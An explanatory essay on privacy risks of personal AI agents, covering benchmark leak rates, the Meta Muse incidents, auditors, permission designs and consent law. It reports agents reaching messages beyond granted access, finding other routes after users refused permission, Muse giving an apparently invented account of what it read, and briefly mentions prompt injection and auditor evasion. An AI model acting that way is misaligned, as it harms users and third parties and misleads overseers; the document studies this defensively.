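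Agents read more when they work with live software. The live agents averaged 5.1 reading steps, and one run took 32, compared with an average of 1.9 in the ready-written records. When a live agent's search finds nothing, it tries other words and opens whatever turns up. Some of the search tools also returned the full text of each message instead of a list of titles. This complicates the suggestion that an assistant could search the inbox for Ana's name and use only the relevant line, because, depending on how the search works, every message that mentions her might enter the model's context before it can pick out that line.

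Each scenario came with a list of sensitive facts that the agent's final message should not reveal, 1,175 in all. With nothing restraining the agents, 79.2% of these facts reached their context, and the agents revealed at least one in 46.8% of the tasks. The first percentage is a share of facts and the second a share of tasks, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of facts that the agents withheld.

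The 79.2% reflects more than carelessness. A single email often contains both information the task needs and information it doesn't, and the agent can't tell until it opens the email. Ana might write that she would love to come on Friday and mention her illness in the next sentence. PrivacyPeek, the test in which people decided by hand what each task needed, addresses unnecessary opening more directly because it examines which sensitive records an agent retrieves. However, as Wang and Zhang point out, it supplied the agent's path instead of leaving the agent to find one.

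Leak rates varied widely among the five models, with GPT-5.4 leaking in 33.4% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 58.8%. Reading less did not prevent leaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash took in the smallest share of the protected facts, 62.4%, and averaged 3.4 reading steps to GPT-5.4's 6.8, yet it leaked in 40.3% of tasks. Wang and Zhang suspect that a model that reads little may just be bad at exploring. Supporters of wide input can take some encouragement from GPT-5.4, which read the most and leaked the least, but it still leaked in a third of the tasks even though nobody was trying to trick it.

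### Agents that do the job and say too much

An agent can be good at completing tasks and still share information it should withhold. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 computer-use agents, which work across a person's apps, on 117 scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. For each scenario, the researchers decided in advance what the message had to include and what it had to leave out. In the main test, the agents received the contents of the apps as text, so the results cover what they passed on, not what they chose to open.

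The 15 agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios on average, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the message needed, doing so 96.6% of the time, but it leaked in 98.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 included what was needed 81.2% of the time and leaked in 13.7% of scenarios. A company that tested only whether its agent finished the job would rank Gemini above Claude, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about privacy.

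An agent can also keep its leak rate down by refusing to send anything. To allow for this, Goel and Gurevych divide the leak rate, L, by the share of scenarios in which the agent made an attempt, where R is its refusal rate:

L(engaged) = L / (1 − R)

One agent leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in about a third (32.4%) of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so rarely that excluding refusals raises its leak rate only to 14.0%.

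These rates are all higher than a user should expect in daily life because of how the researchers chose the scenarios. They began with 28 ordinary requests, used software to generate variations, and kept those in which other models completed the task and leaked. They present the scores as a way to compare agents, not as a forecast. The test is still worrying for products like Muse and Dots because the main difficulty in 75 of the 117 scenarios was a vague instruction, such as "summarise my list", which an agent may take as permission to pass on everything it can see. An instruction to deal with anything that comes up is even vaguer. The agents still leaked when they worked through the apps on screen, as a real user's agent would, and in some cases they leaked more.

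An agent with memory can also say too much by repeating a fact from one session in a later one. An assistant that learned about Ana's illness while moving the dinner might mention it months later in a note to her colleagues. Mireshghallah and colleagues built CIMemories (2025) to test whether models with persistent memory limit what they share according to the setting in which they learned it. Goel and Gurevych note that it does not cover agents moving between live apps.

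### Muse and private messages

The first of two episodes involving Meta's Muse is still in dispute. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that in September 2026 the Inc. columnist Jason Aten was messaging a colleague about the new iPhones when Muse sent him a notification. It suggested that the conversation would make a good column and offered to do the research. It also pointed him to a message from his editor. Aten wrote that he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered refusing it.

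Meta denied this. Its vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, said the Mac version of Muse cannot read messages unless the user turns on both Muse's message connector and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that gives an app access to almost everything stored on the computer. According to *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a second executive, David Singleton, said that the connector stays greyed out until Full Disk Access is on, that macOS asks the user to confirm the change, and that the app then restarts. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read his messages.

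Independent developers mostly sided with Meta on the technical point. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes testing whether his own Mac app could open the message database. macOS blocked it because it lacked Full Disk Access. He then tried controlling another program that had the permission, and macOS displayed a warning that Aten would surely have noticed. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, tried to recreate the episode and concluded that Aten must have granted access at some point. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) thinks one of Aten's later articles suggests that he turned the setting on and then off again. If Muse could still read the messages after that, the fault might lie with macOS, but Heer finds Aten's account too unclear to say.

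Aten asked Muse how it had seen the conversation. Muse answered that it had read his notifications, but Reece thinks it made up that answer. An agent's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of what it opened. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, complains that a Mac user has no way to see what an app did with Full Disk Access. A log of every file Muse had read might have settled the dispute quickly.

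The second episode is better documented. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reported for Reuters on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta staff described unwanted behaviour by Muse. Muse had reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not connected to it. A colleague then discovered that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to read notifications.

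Reuters tried to replicate this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it got them from the notifications on an Android phone. On an Apple laptop, it combined the screenshot tool with accessibility settings, which help disabled people operate computers. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) reports that an iPhone blocked the same requests. Muse did not have to break Signal's encryption because it could read messages once they were decrypted for display on the recipient's screen.

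The tests confirm that Muse could reach Signal by a route that bypassed its list of connected apps, but the testers had asked it for the messages. The evidence that Muse also used the route without being asked, as in the employee's case, comes from the posts by Meta's staff.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. This is compatible with what Reuters found, because the employee had probably let Muse read her notifications during setup without realising that they included her sister's messages. Muse could open more than the list of connected apps showed, which is a problem for anyone trying to confine an agent.

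Some of the posts describe what might be a different failure. One employee, who normally used Muse for fishing forecasts, received balances for two bank accounts although he had never shared his banking details with it. He feared they belonged to someone else. Roberts said that many such messages were hallucinations, invented by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Paul could not establish which explanation was right. If Muse invented the balances, it didn't leak anyone's data, but it still gave the user false information.

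### Telling the agent to be careful

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to put an instruction in its prompt, the text that a developer gives a model before it starts work. When Wang and Zhang added a general request to respect privacy, the share of tasks with a leak fell from 46.8% to 43.0%. They then told the agents instead to apply one of the checker's three rules, on identifying facts, necessity or appropriateness. The agents still leaked in 40.7% of tasks on average, and the choice of rule made little difference.

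Agents given the general instruction explored less, which cut the text they processed by about a third. If leaks came mainly from reading too much, this should have helped more than it did.

An instruction to be careful may be weak because the model has to follow it while writing a friendly, complete reply, with the sensitive fact a few lines up in its context. To judge whether the fact is appropriate to include, the model must also keep track of who said what to whom and on what terms. Wang and Zhang suggest that this judgement is difficult unless those details are explicit, but they have not tested the idea separately.

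### Handing over only what the task needs

A developer can instead keep the sensitive fact away from the agent. Bagdasarian and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with AirGapAgent, which withholds information before the agent starts. For Ana's dinner, a design of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. A separate filter holds the user's records and receives the request to move the dinner.
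2. It selects the free evenings, Ana's address and the booking.
3. The agent receives those three items and nothing else.
4. The agent writes to Ana and the restaurant.

This applies the principle of least privilege to facts, and it protects Ana from an agent that discloses too much as well as from planted instructions. It is the only restraint discussed here that would keep her illness out of the agent's context altogether.

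But the filter has to choose what to pass on before anyone knows how the task will go. It might leave out the message about Ana's treatment, and the agent would have no reason to ask for it. Or, to avoid leaving out something needed, it might hand over too much, as the models did when Zhou and colleagues asked them to predict which details they could do without. The filter also needs wide access to choose. Giving that access to the filter instead of the agent is a real improvement if the filter is a small program on the user's phone and the agent runs on a company's computers. If the same company runs both, the user mainly gains protection against the agent's mistakes.

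### Rules on tools and destinations

Agents act by calling tools, such as "read calendar" or "send email", and ordinary software can check each call against a list of rules. In 2025, Shi and colleagues introduced Progent, which lets developers program which calls an agent may make, and Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which is designed to defeat prompt injection. Because the rules sit outside the language model, an attacker can't remove them by prompting the model.

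For the dinner, the rules might let the agent read the calendar, email only Ana, and change one booking. A stranger's planted request to forward the inbox would then fail because the rules don't allow email to the stranger's address. According to Wang and Zhang, the weakness of such systems is that they don't inspect what a permitted call contains. The rules have to let the agent write to the restaurant, and that message could still say that Ana is ill.

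Sentinel, the separate system that manages Muse's permissions, is a safeguard of this general type. It controls access to the internet and to connected services, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But in the Reuters tests, Muse reached Signal through the phone and the laptop themselves. Controls on connected services are of limited use if the agent can read the same messages off the screen.

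The iPhone result suggests that the operating system's maker can close that gap. Apple announced in October that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant (statement reproduced in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*). It warned that the risk would grow as agents became more capable, and that access to a communication app also affects the people the user writes to. In November, an update restricted the accessibility route on Macs and added permissions specifically for agents.

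However, making a permission harder to grant doesn't make it narrower. Tsai, who develops a spam filter for the Mac, would like access to the user's mail and nothing else. But the filter only works properly with Full Disk Access, which also gives it the user's messages and browsing history. Heer objects that Apple's own assistant, Siri, already has deep access to the system, so rules that restrict other companies' agents could protect Siri from competition as well as protecting users. He doesn't think Apple's motive is to limit competition, but he would prefer lawmakers to set the limits.

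### Checking each message before it goes

An auditor examines what the agent is about to send. The one that Wang and Zhang built uses a second language model and works in stages:

1. The agent reads a batch of records, and the auditor leaves them unchanged.
2. The auditor lists the facts in them as flows of information, recording the five parts that Nissenbaum's theory distinguishes, such as the subject and the recipient. It may also give the agent a short note of advice.
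3. The agent drafts a message.
4. The auditor compares the draft with its list. It can let a fact through, have the agent replace it with something vaguer, or block it.
5. If the auditor rejects the draft, the agent writes another.

The researchers ran all 389 tasks with each of the three rules and kept the rest of the setup the same. Three other models decided by majority vote whether each message leaked information, and also scored how well it did what the user had asked.

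| Restraint | Tasks with a leak | Range across the five models | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 33.4–58.8% | 2.60 |
| General privacy instruction | 43.0% | 27.1–53.9% | 2.64 |
| Auditor: does the fact identify someone else? | 26.5% | 23.5–31.4% | 2.55 |
| Auditor: does the task need it? | 19.7% | 18.5–22.4% | 2.59 |
| Auditor: is it appropriate for this recipient? | 17.8% | 16.2–19.3% | 2.59 |

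Using the contextual-integrity rule in the last row, the auditor cut leaks by more than half, and the messages stayed almost as helpful on average. How the rules were enforced mattered far more than how they were worded. Across the four models tested with every rule both ways, leak rates averaged 40.7% when the rules were given as instructions and 21.7% when the auditor applied them.

The auditor also nearly eliminated the differences between models. To find out why, Wang and Zhang swapped the auditor's model, GPT-5.4, for a version of Grok that does not reason before it answers. Leaks rose by 6 to 10 percentage points. Swapping the agent's model instead made no significant difference. A company could therefore put a good auditor in front of a careless agent and get most of the benefit, at least if the agent isn't trying to evade the auditor.

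The last two rows differ little, considering how much supporters of confinement and of contextual integrity disagree. Asking whether the task needs a fact worked nearly as well as asking whether sharing it is appropriate, without a greater loss of helpfulness. But the test applied both rules only to what the agent sent. A supporter of confinement would apply the first rule to what the agent opens, and none of the five conditions did that.

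The auditor barely changed what the agents took in. With the contextual-integrity rule, 74.2% of the protected facts still reached the agent's context, compared with 79.2% with no restraint, and the agents opened about the same number of records either way. The auditor also failed to list 29.5% of the protected facts that the agents read. So out of every 100 protected facts, the agents read about 74, and the auditor missed about 22 of those. Wang and Zhang trace most of the remaining leaks to such missed facts, so they would improve how the auditor lists facts before improving how it judges.

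An auditor also has drawbacks. It roughly doubled the text the models had to process, mostly because the agent then worked with a longer context. It can also protect information so thoroughly that the message becomes useless. When the colleague asked about a patient's appointment and got only a refusal, the judges gave the reply zero for helpfulness. Such cases were no more common with the auditor (11.1% of messages) than without it (12.4%), but the auditor cannot detect when it has removed the answer along with the secret.

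The 17.8% is provisional. The records were all invented, the AI judges agreed with one another least often on the condition that came out best, and no human has yet checked their verdicts. Goel and Gurevych, by contrast, had two people score a tenth of their test, and the results closely matched the automatic scoring. Wang and Zhang suspect that their leak rates are too low because they had to leave out scenarios with group conversations, where an agent can easily reveal something to too many people at once. Their auditor is designed to let messages through if it fails, so it is unsuitable as a defence against an attacker who can make it fail.

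Other measures may work too. Goel and Gurevych tried three lightweight interventions. In the scenarios that agents attempted, these cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points, and the agents also included more of the information they were supposed to send.

### Sealed machines

An auditor that stops the agent from telling the restaurant about Ana's illness doesn't stop the company that runs the agent from keeping that information. Two other designs address this by running the agent either on the user's own device or in a sealed cloud machine that even the company operating it can't see into.

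Muse gives each person's agent its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from everyone else's, but Axios notes that it runs on Meta's infrastructure. Only the planned confidential version would be sealed, and Meta hopes to release it before the end of 2026.

Such a machine would protect Ana from Meta's staff, its advertising business and its training runs, but not from the agent, which would still have her message and could send it to the restaurant. Processing on the user's phone has the same limit. In the Signal episode, for example, encryption kept the message secret from everyone between the two sisters but did not protect it once an agent could read the recipient's notifications.

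Sealing also depends on choices that Ana can't see. Heer points out that iPhone backups include the user's message history by default, in a form that Apple can decrypt. Someone can turn on stronger encryption for their own backups, but the people they write to may not have. Even if Ana protects her own copy of the conversation, Apple may still be able to decrypt the user's copy in a backup.

A sealed machine might make an agent's mistakes harder to investigate. If a user of the confidential version received someone else's bank balance, Meta could not look inside to trace the source. The user would need a reliable log of what the agent had read and sent, stored where the agent could not alter it.

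### How narrow an agent's use can be

Developers can currently make an agent with wide access considerably more discreet about what it sends, but making it selective about what it reads is harder. In the best-documented test, the most effective restraint barely changed what the agent read. The measures that do limit reading, such as a filter or a block in the operating system, work by removing some of the agent's access.

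How much the remaining leaks matter depends on how often an assistant meets a task like those in the test. Suppose it handles a thousand tasks a year, and twenty of them involve a sensitive fact and someone who shouldn't have it. At Wang and Zhang's rates, the assistant would leak in about nine of those twenty with no restraint and in three or four with the auditor. Many people would accept that in return for the help if the leaks only exposed a shopping list. But even one leak of Ana's illness to the wrong person would be too many, so it would be wiser to keep her message out of the assistant's reach unless the task calls for it.

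Better models and auditors could change this judgement. Claude Opus 4.7's score suggests that an agent can be useful while saying much less than its rivals, and newer models may do better still. The most persuasive test would use real inboxes, plant instructions in some of the messages, and have people rather than models judge the leaks. If an agent with full access leaked in fewer than one in a thousand risky tasks in that test, the main reason to keep records from it would be what the company might do with them.

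Researchers would still need to test what the agent reads. An agent would show that wide permission can go with narrow reading if it had to find the records it needed for itself and opened few beyond those that people had judged necessary. Researchers could probably test this by combining the hand-made judgements in PrivacyPeek with the live software in AgentPrivArena, Wang and Zhang's test.

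## Whether users can give meaningful consent

If a user knows that an assistant will read ten years of messages and wants its help anyway, it isn't obvious that a developer or regulator should stop them. Supporters of broad data access can accept that agents open more data than they need and still argue that the user should decide.

### The case for leaving it to users

People differ in what they are willing to share. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight. One traveller may be happy for an agent to work out the departure city from the phone's location, while another would rather type it in. Someone with memory loss might sensibly give an assistant access to everything, and a journalist with confidential sources might share almost nothing. A single rule would be wrong for at least one of them, and each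 knows their own circumstances better than a regulator does.

Solove (2024), a leading critic of consent, accepts much of this in *Murky Consent*. He points out that some people want to trade their data for discounts or have their location tracked for some benefit, and he thinks autonomy requires some freedom to choose even when people choose badly. Consent also changes the moral character of an act. Solove quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party".

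This argument is only as good as the consent, which has to be informed, specific, freely given and possible to withdraw.

### What users know when they agree

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated how long an American internet user would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The estimate was 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, based on about 1,462 sites at 10 minutes each. People then spent about 72 minutes a day online. The number of sites was a rough projection from monthly figures, and the plausible range for the total was 181 to 304 hours.

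Reading time is a smaller obstacle for an assistant. Someone who connects 20 apps could read 20 policies of that length in a little over three hours, but might not understand them. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to decide whether their child could use a learning app. Each parent saw one of six versions of the app's privacy policy, then answered six questions about it. Parents who saw the plain-text version spent a median of 10 seconds on it. Of these parents, 17.4% got at least five answers right, but 81.5% said they understood the terms.

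In three of the versions, parents could agree regardless of their score. Of those who got at least five answers right, 96.9% agreed, compared with 97.3% of those who got fewer. The parents were only imagining that their child wanted the app, and might have read more carefully if their child's real data had been at stake. Still, a company could not have told from these agreements which parents had understood the policy.

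Shorter privacy policies don't solve the problem. Solove describes experiments by Omri Ben-Shahar in which simplifying a notice had essentially no effect on how well people understood it. A short notice also has to leave out details that might matter. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and writes that he doesn't know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell.

Even a user who read and understood everything would struggle to foresee what an AI could infer. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) showed that language models could work out people's location, age and other characteristics from ordinary online posts, often even after anonymisation software had removed the personal details it recognised. *Beyond PII* (2025) found a similar weakness in tools that warn people before they send a message. These tools can catch a city's name but are much less effective with indirect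 clues, such as a landmark found only in that city. The risk also grows with use, because clues from separate conversations can add up, as *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes.

*InferPriv* (2026) applies the same idea to messages that an assistant sends. A second model sees only the outgoing message and makes up to three guesses about a private characteristic of the person behind it. If the person needs transport, the model has to guess the underlying reason, such as an illness, because the message may state the need itself openly. A user could therefore approve every word of an email to a restaurant without realising what a reader could infer from it.

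Nobody can yet tell a user how likely their messages are to reveal a particular secret. People also consent to surgery without knowing how it will turn out, but a surgeon can usually give them some idea of the odds.

### Agreeing to access that changes later

Consent to a purpose as broad as "help with my life" is hardly specific. Asking for consent to specific tools and data at installation is difficult because, as Wu and colleagues explain, what an agent will need often isn't known yet.

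The tools can also change after sign-up. In one demonstration by Kochar and colleagues, an update adds an email sender and a behaviour tracker. Their solution is to record the kinds of tool the user accepted at sign-up. Software checks every use of a tool against this record and keeps any new kind of tool off until the user approves it. This would work well for a new email sender, but it would not help if the company kept the same tool and began using its data differently.

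An agent can also comply with a refusal and still defeat its purpose. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that looked for another way to do the task when refused permission. That can be useful if the agent finds a way that doesn't need sensitive data. But suppose a user refuses access to messages because they don't want the assistant to learn about Ana's health. The assistant could still defeat that purpose, without exceeding its permissions, by searching the shared calendar for her hospital appointments.

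More specific consent usually means more requests. European law expects separate consent for each purpose, and Solove argues that the repeated requests wear people out and make them less likely to consider each one.

### Banners that steer the answer

Most of the evidence on how design affects consent comes from cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept tracking. A designer can select "agree" in advance, make that button more eye-catching, or require extra steps to refuse. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) tested all eight combinations of these three features on what participants believed were independent news sites.

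*Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022) summarises several earlier studies. In one, leaving the "refuse" button off the first screen raised consent by about 22%. In another, manipulative design made people almost four times as likely to accept a costly service. In a third, people could recognise such designs but did not understand how the designs could harm them.

These numbers may not hold exactly in real life. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) warns that people in an experiment may share data more readily because they expect the researchers to protect it. An assistant's set-up screens also differ from a cookie banner, since the user has chosen the product and may want to give it access. But the company still designs the screens, and the Meta employee whose sister's Signal messages reached Muse had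 probably accepted a default during set-up.

*Contextual Consent* (2026) combined records from a large online platform with a randomised experiment there and found that people's choices on one consent request affected their choices on others. If a company asked for access to a user's calendar first and their inbox a week later, the order might therefore affect the user's answers, even if each request were fair.

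A request can also be hard to refuse because of what the user would lose. An assistant can't reschedule a dinner without a calendar, so asking for the calendar isn't improper pressure. It would be improper for the assistant to refuse to work unless the user also let the company train on their messages. Under the GDPR, regulators presume that consent is not free when a company makes a service depend on data the service doesn't need. Californian law is looser and lets a business charge people more for refusing if the difference reflects the value of their data. Solove adds that companies can often design a service so that the extra data appears necessary.

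### Taking data back

Withdrawing consent is easy if it only means turning off a setting, but getting the data back is harder. Kochar and colleagues found that OpenAI may keep deleted chats beyond its usual 30 days when the law requires it. Google keeps requests made through its Gemini developer service for 55 days to detect abuse. Someone who has turned off activity storage in Gemini but sends feedback also gives Google the previous 24 hours of their chats. Few users will know about these exceptions when they agree, though there are reasons for them.

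Agents make it harder to withdraw consent because they pass data to other agents. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a trip. The assistant sends the request to a travel company's agent, which passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user may know only about the assistant and have no idea who else to ask to delete the data.

Kochar and colleagues tested a similar chain in which an agent asked eight technology publishers about a phone on the user's behalf. The agent attached the user's privacy preference to every request, and publishers that honoured it stopped logging. But the preference barely changed the model provider's own log of which publishers the agent had contacted and what it had asked. If an agent in the middle of a chain drops the preference, those further along can't honour it.

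Whether a company respects a user's choice also depends on when its software checks that choice. A company might queue a user's conversations for training on Monday, and the user might withdraw consent on Tuesday. Unless the software checks again before training starts, the conversations will still be used.

### Controls in 30 products

Kochar and colleagues set out the choices that users of agents should have, then checked how many products offer them. They audited 30 products and found 788 settings and actions, 567 of which fitted one of their five categories. The table gives one example from each category. The totals vary because not every control applies to every product.

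| Category | What the user decides | Products that document such a control |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether AI may be added to a product or run in the background | Stop proactive suggestions and background AI: 8 of 24 |
| Collection | What the agent may gather, including traces such as deleted text | Limit screen and activity capture: 4 of 18 |
| Secondary use | Whether data may serve advertising, profiling, training or human review, or travel further than the task needs | Refuse sale or sharing for advertising: 14 of 29 |
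| Persistence | Whether the agent stays after the task, starts new work or spreads to other apps | Revoke an agent's access and clear its working state: 11 of 28 |
| Autonomy | Which decisions the agent may make without asking | Require approval before the agent acts: 19 of 28 |

Users could refuse model training in 18 of 29 products, but could refuse the use of their data for analytics or product improvement in only 7. Slightly fewer products let them refuse human review. Companies stated the default for only 40% of the settings and actions, and for 19% of those that required users to write to the company to opt out. Users who don't know that a setting is on have little reason to look for it.

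The audit covered what companies wrote about their controls and didn't test whether the controls work. It was done from the United States, so it may have missed options available only in Europe.

They did build eight demonstrations. In four of these, the user gets the same result whether the privacy preferences are on or off. For example, someone planning a trip to Japan gets the same itinerary, but with the preferences on, the system doesn't consult the user's history or keep anything about the trip after the conversation. In a booking demonstration, the preferences change what the agent may do. When they are off, the platform treats its own default settings as consent, and four of six actions go ahead without the user's approval. When they are on, the agent has to ask before doing anything the user hasn't already allowed, and if the user is away, it doesn't act.

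This is good evidence that companies often keep data they don't need for the answer. It is weaker evidence that privacy has no drawbacks, because the researchers chose the tasks, and most did not depend on the user's past. In the demonstration with two conversations, if the assistant discards the first, the user would have to repeat that they are vegetarian when they ask about restaurants.

A system can keep making inferences about a user even if it deletes the results. When a user opts out in the web-search demonstration, the system still infers facts about their health and money but doesn't save them. A developer can switch off a separate program built to infer illnesses, but it is harder to stop a general-purpose model from inferring one while it answers a question.

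### Solove's dilemma

Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argued that even careful people cannot manage their privacy one decision at a time, because too many organisations hold data about them and much of the harm comes from combining data that seemed harmless when they shared it. A user might reasonably agree to share a calendar, then a shopping account, then a fitness record, without ever deciding whether any company should have all three.

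Consent often fails to protect people, but if the law decides for them which uses of data are acceptable, they lose the freedom to choose. Solove calls this the consent dilemma. For example, a law might deny a person with memory loss a useful aid because most people would be unwise to use it.

In *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis (2026) rejects assumptions that he thinks both sides of the debate share. One is that people would have the right level of privacy if they made better decisions. Another is that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it, which is plainly untrue of an inbox, since it also holds other people's messages. If he is right, improving users' choices cannot be enough to protect privacy.

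Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, think the law's standard for consent has been too low. They would require companies to show that people understood what they agreed to. Solove later proposed keeping consent but letting it justify much less, with legal duties on companies that would still apply after a user clicks "agree".

Because users can change a default, a narrow one can soften the dilemma without removing it. Kochar and colleagues would have an assistant start with only the data its task needs and let users who understand the consequences give it access to more. This protects people who never look at the settings, but some who would benefit from a wider setting will never find it.

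### Refusing once for every site

A user could state a preference once and have software repeat it, instead of answering thousands of banners. An early system, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), let websites describe their practices in a form that browsers could read, but nobody enforced it and it never spread widely. Do Not Track, a signal that browsers sent to websites, also failed because it relied on companies to cooperate.

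Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that tells each site that the user refuses the sale and sharing of their data. California requires businesses to respect the signal and will require every browser to offer it from 2027. Attorneys general in California, Colorado and Connecticut have enforced it, sometimes in court. Kochar and colleagues, one of whom helped design GPC, describe compliance as improving slowly.

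A standing refusal requires less of people than consent does, because they can say no without foreseeing every harm that might follow from saying yes. However, one such refusal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), mainly governs what companies do with data after they collect it, and doesn't specify which messages an assistant should leave unopened.

A signal that carries a user's privacy preferences depends on the browser, which can attach it to every request. An agent's requests, though, may pass through several other systems. The two main standards that agents use to reach tools and one another have no field for privacy preferences, so Kochar and colleagues put the signal in a general-purpose field. Companies would have to agree on a dedicated field, and the law would have to make every recipient obey the signal.

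### Asking every time

An assistant could ask for each piece of data when a task requires it. For example, if it asked to open Ana's messages while arranging a dinner, the user would know which dinner the request was for and could judge whether the messages mattered. Each permission would be far more specific than one given at sign-up, but an assistant that works all day may have to ask dozens of times.

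People get tired of permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

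Users might do better by setting a few rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs with 113 people who did not work in software. They all supervised the same imaginary day, in which an agent tried to take 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, including reading the user's bank transactions and private messages.

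The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private information.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Agent read bank transactions | Agent read private messages |
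|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| User sets rules in advance | 40% | 49% | 54% |

The rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps they trusted these requests because they had set the rules themselves. Participants felt about equally in control with all three designs, so a company couldn't find the problem by asking its users whether they felt in control.

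The differences between the designs are less certain than the table suggests. Yan recruited extra people for the third group after the original random assignment, and its difference from the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The study also didn't put anyone's real messages at risk. But the first group's result is worrying by itself, because about a third of people who saw every request let the agent read private messages that the task didn't need.

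Commercial agents often offer few options between constant permission prompts and a model that reviews actions automatically. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users may have almost no control over that model. It might be better for agents to ask only about unusual or sensitive access and to explain why the task needs it.

### A quiz before consent counts

Frischmann and Rajtmajer point out that companies already use short lessons and quizzes to train staff, and could use them to check whether a user understands an agreement. Ma and colleagues tried this in three of their six versions. Parents who got fewer than five answers right had to review the material and retake the quiz, and those who failed twice could not consent.

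Two-thirds of the parents who retook the quiz improved their score, but many still failed. Counting both attempts, 67 of the 151 parents in these three groups (44%) passed. Parents who read the policy and then saw a short slide summary did best on the first attempt, with 41.7% passing, but after statistical correction this was not reliably better than the result for the plain text.

The checks also irritated some parents. In the version with short sections, explanations and a possible retake, 43.6% called the process a burden, compared with 17.4% for plain text. If an assistant used the same checks, more than half of its users might be unable to turn on a feature they wanted. The company would then have a strong reason to make the questions easier.

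A quiz could be worth the trouble for a few important decisions, such as giving an assistant access to a whole inbox or letting a company train on private messages. It would at least stop the company from treating ten seconds of scrolling as informed agreement. It could check whether users know that the assistant makes inferences, but it couldn't teach them every inference the assistant might make.

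### An agent that says yes for the user

Software could learn to answer data requests for people, who may be too busy to answer themselves and too inconsistent to write rules. Wu and colleagues showed 205 people situations in which an assistant might share their data. They used the answers to train a system that predicts a person's data-sharing decisions from that person's past choices and those of similar people.

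The system predicted the right answer 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was most confident. With no record of the person's earlier choices, it was right 66.9% of the time, though a history of one to four requests raised this by about 10.8 percentage points. An assistant that made a thousand decisions a year at 85.1% accuracy would get about 149 wrong. Some mistakes would only withhold a harmless fact, but others might disclose an illness. The system could reduce the harm by deciding only when it was confident and asking the user about the rest.

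Past choices are also an unreliable guide to what people want. If a tired user has approved 50 requests without reading them, the system may learn that this user likes to share. Wu and colleagues found that people in their study often gave too much or too little permission, so even a system that perfectly predicts someone's next answer could be predicting a mistake.

Kochar and colleagues would not let an agent express any privacy preferences on the user's behalf. That seems too strict for refusals, since an agent that declined unnecessary requests would save the user work and do little harm. Letting the agent agree to requests is riskier, especially if the company that wants the data also runs the agent. The user would have agreed once to let the software decide, and might never learn that it had said yes to opening Ana's messages.

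## Whether people who are not users can consent

An agent that consents on a user's behalf at least acts for someone who chose to install it. Ana made no such choice, and neither did the flatmate whose phone calls the kitchen microphone picks up. A patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe is in a similar position, because the doctor, not the patient, is the user.

A non-user can consent only if they know that an AI is taking in information about them, have a chance to say yes or no, and can get the AI to leave the information alone or delete it by refusing. Many non-users don't have all three, even though this standard is lower than meaningful consent, which also requires the person to understand what a company might do with the information later.

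### Bystanders and the small white light

Meta's glasses have a small white light that blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, cites a study by the German non-profit HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

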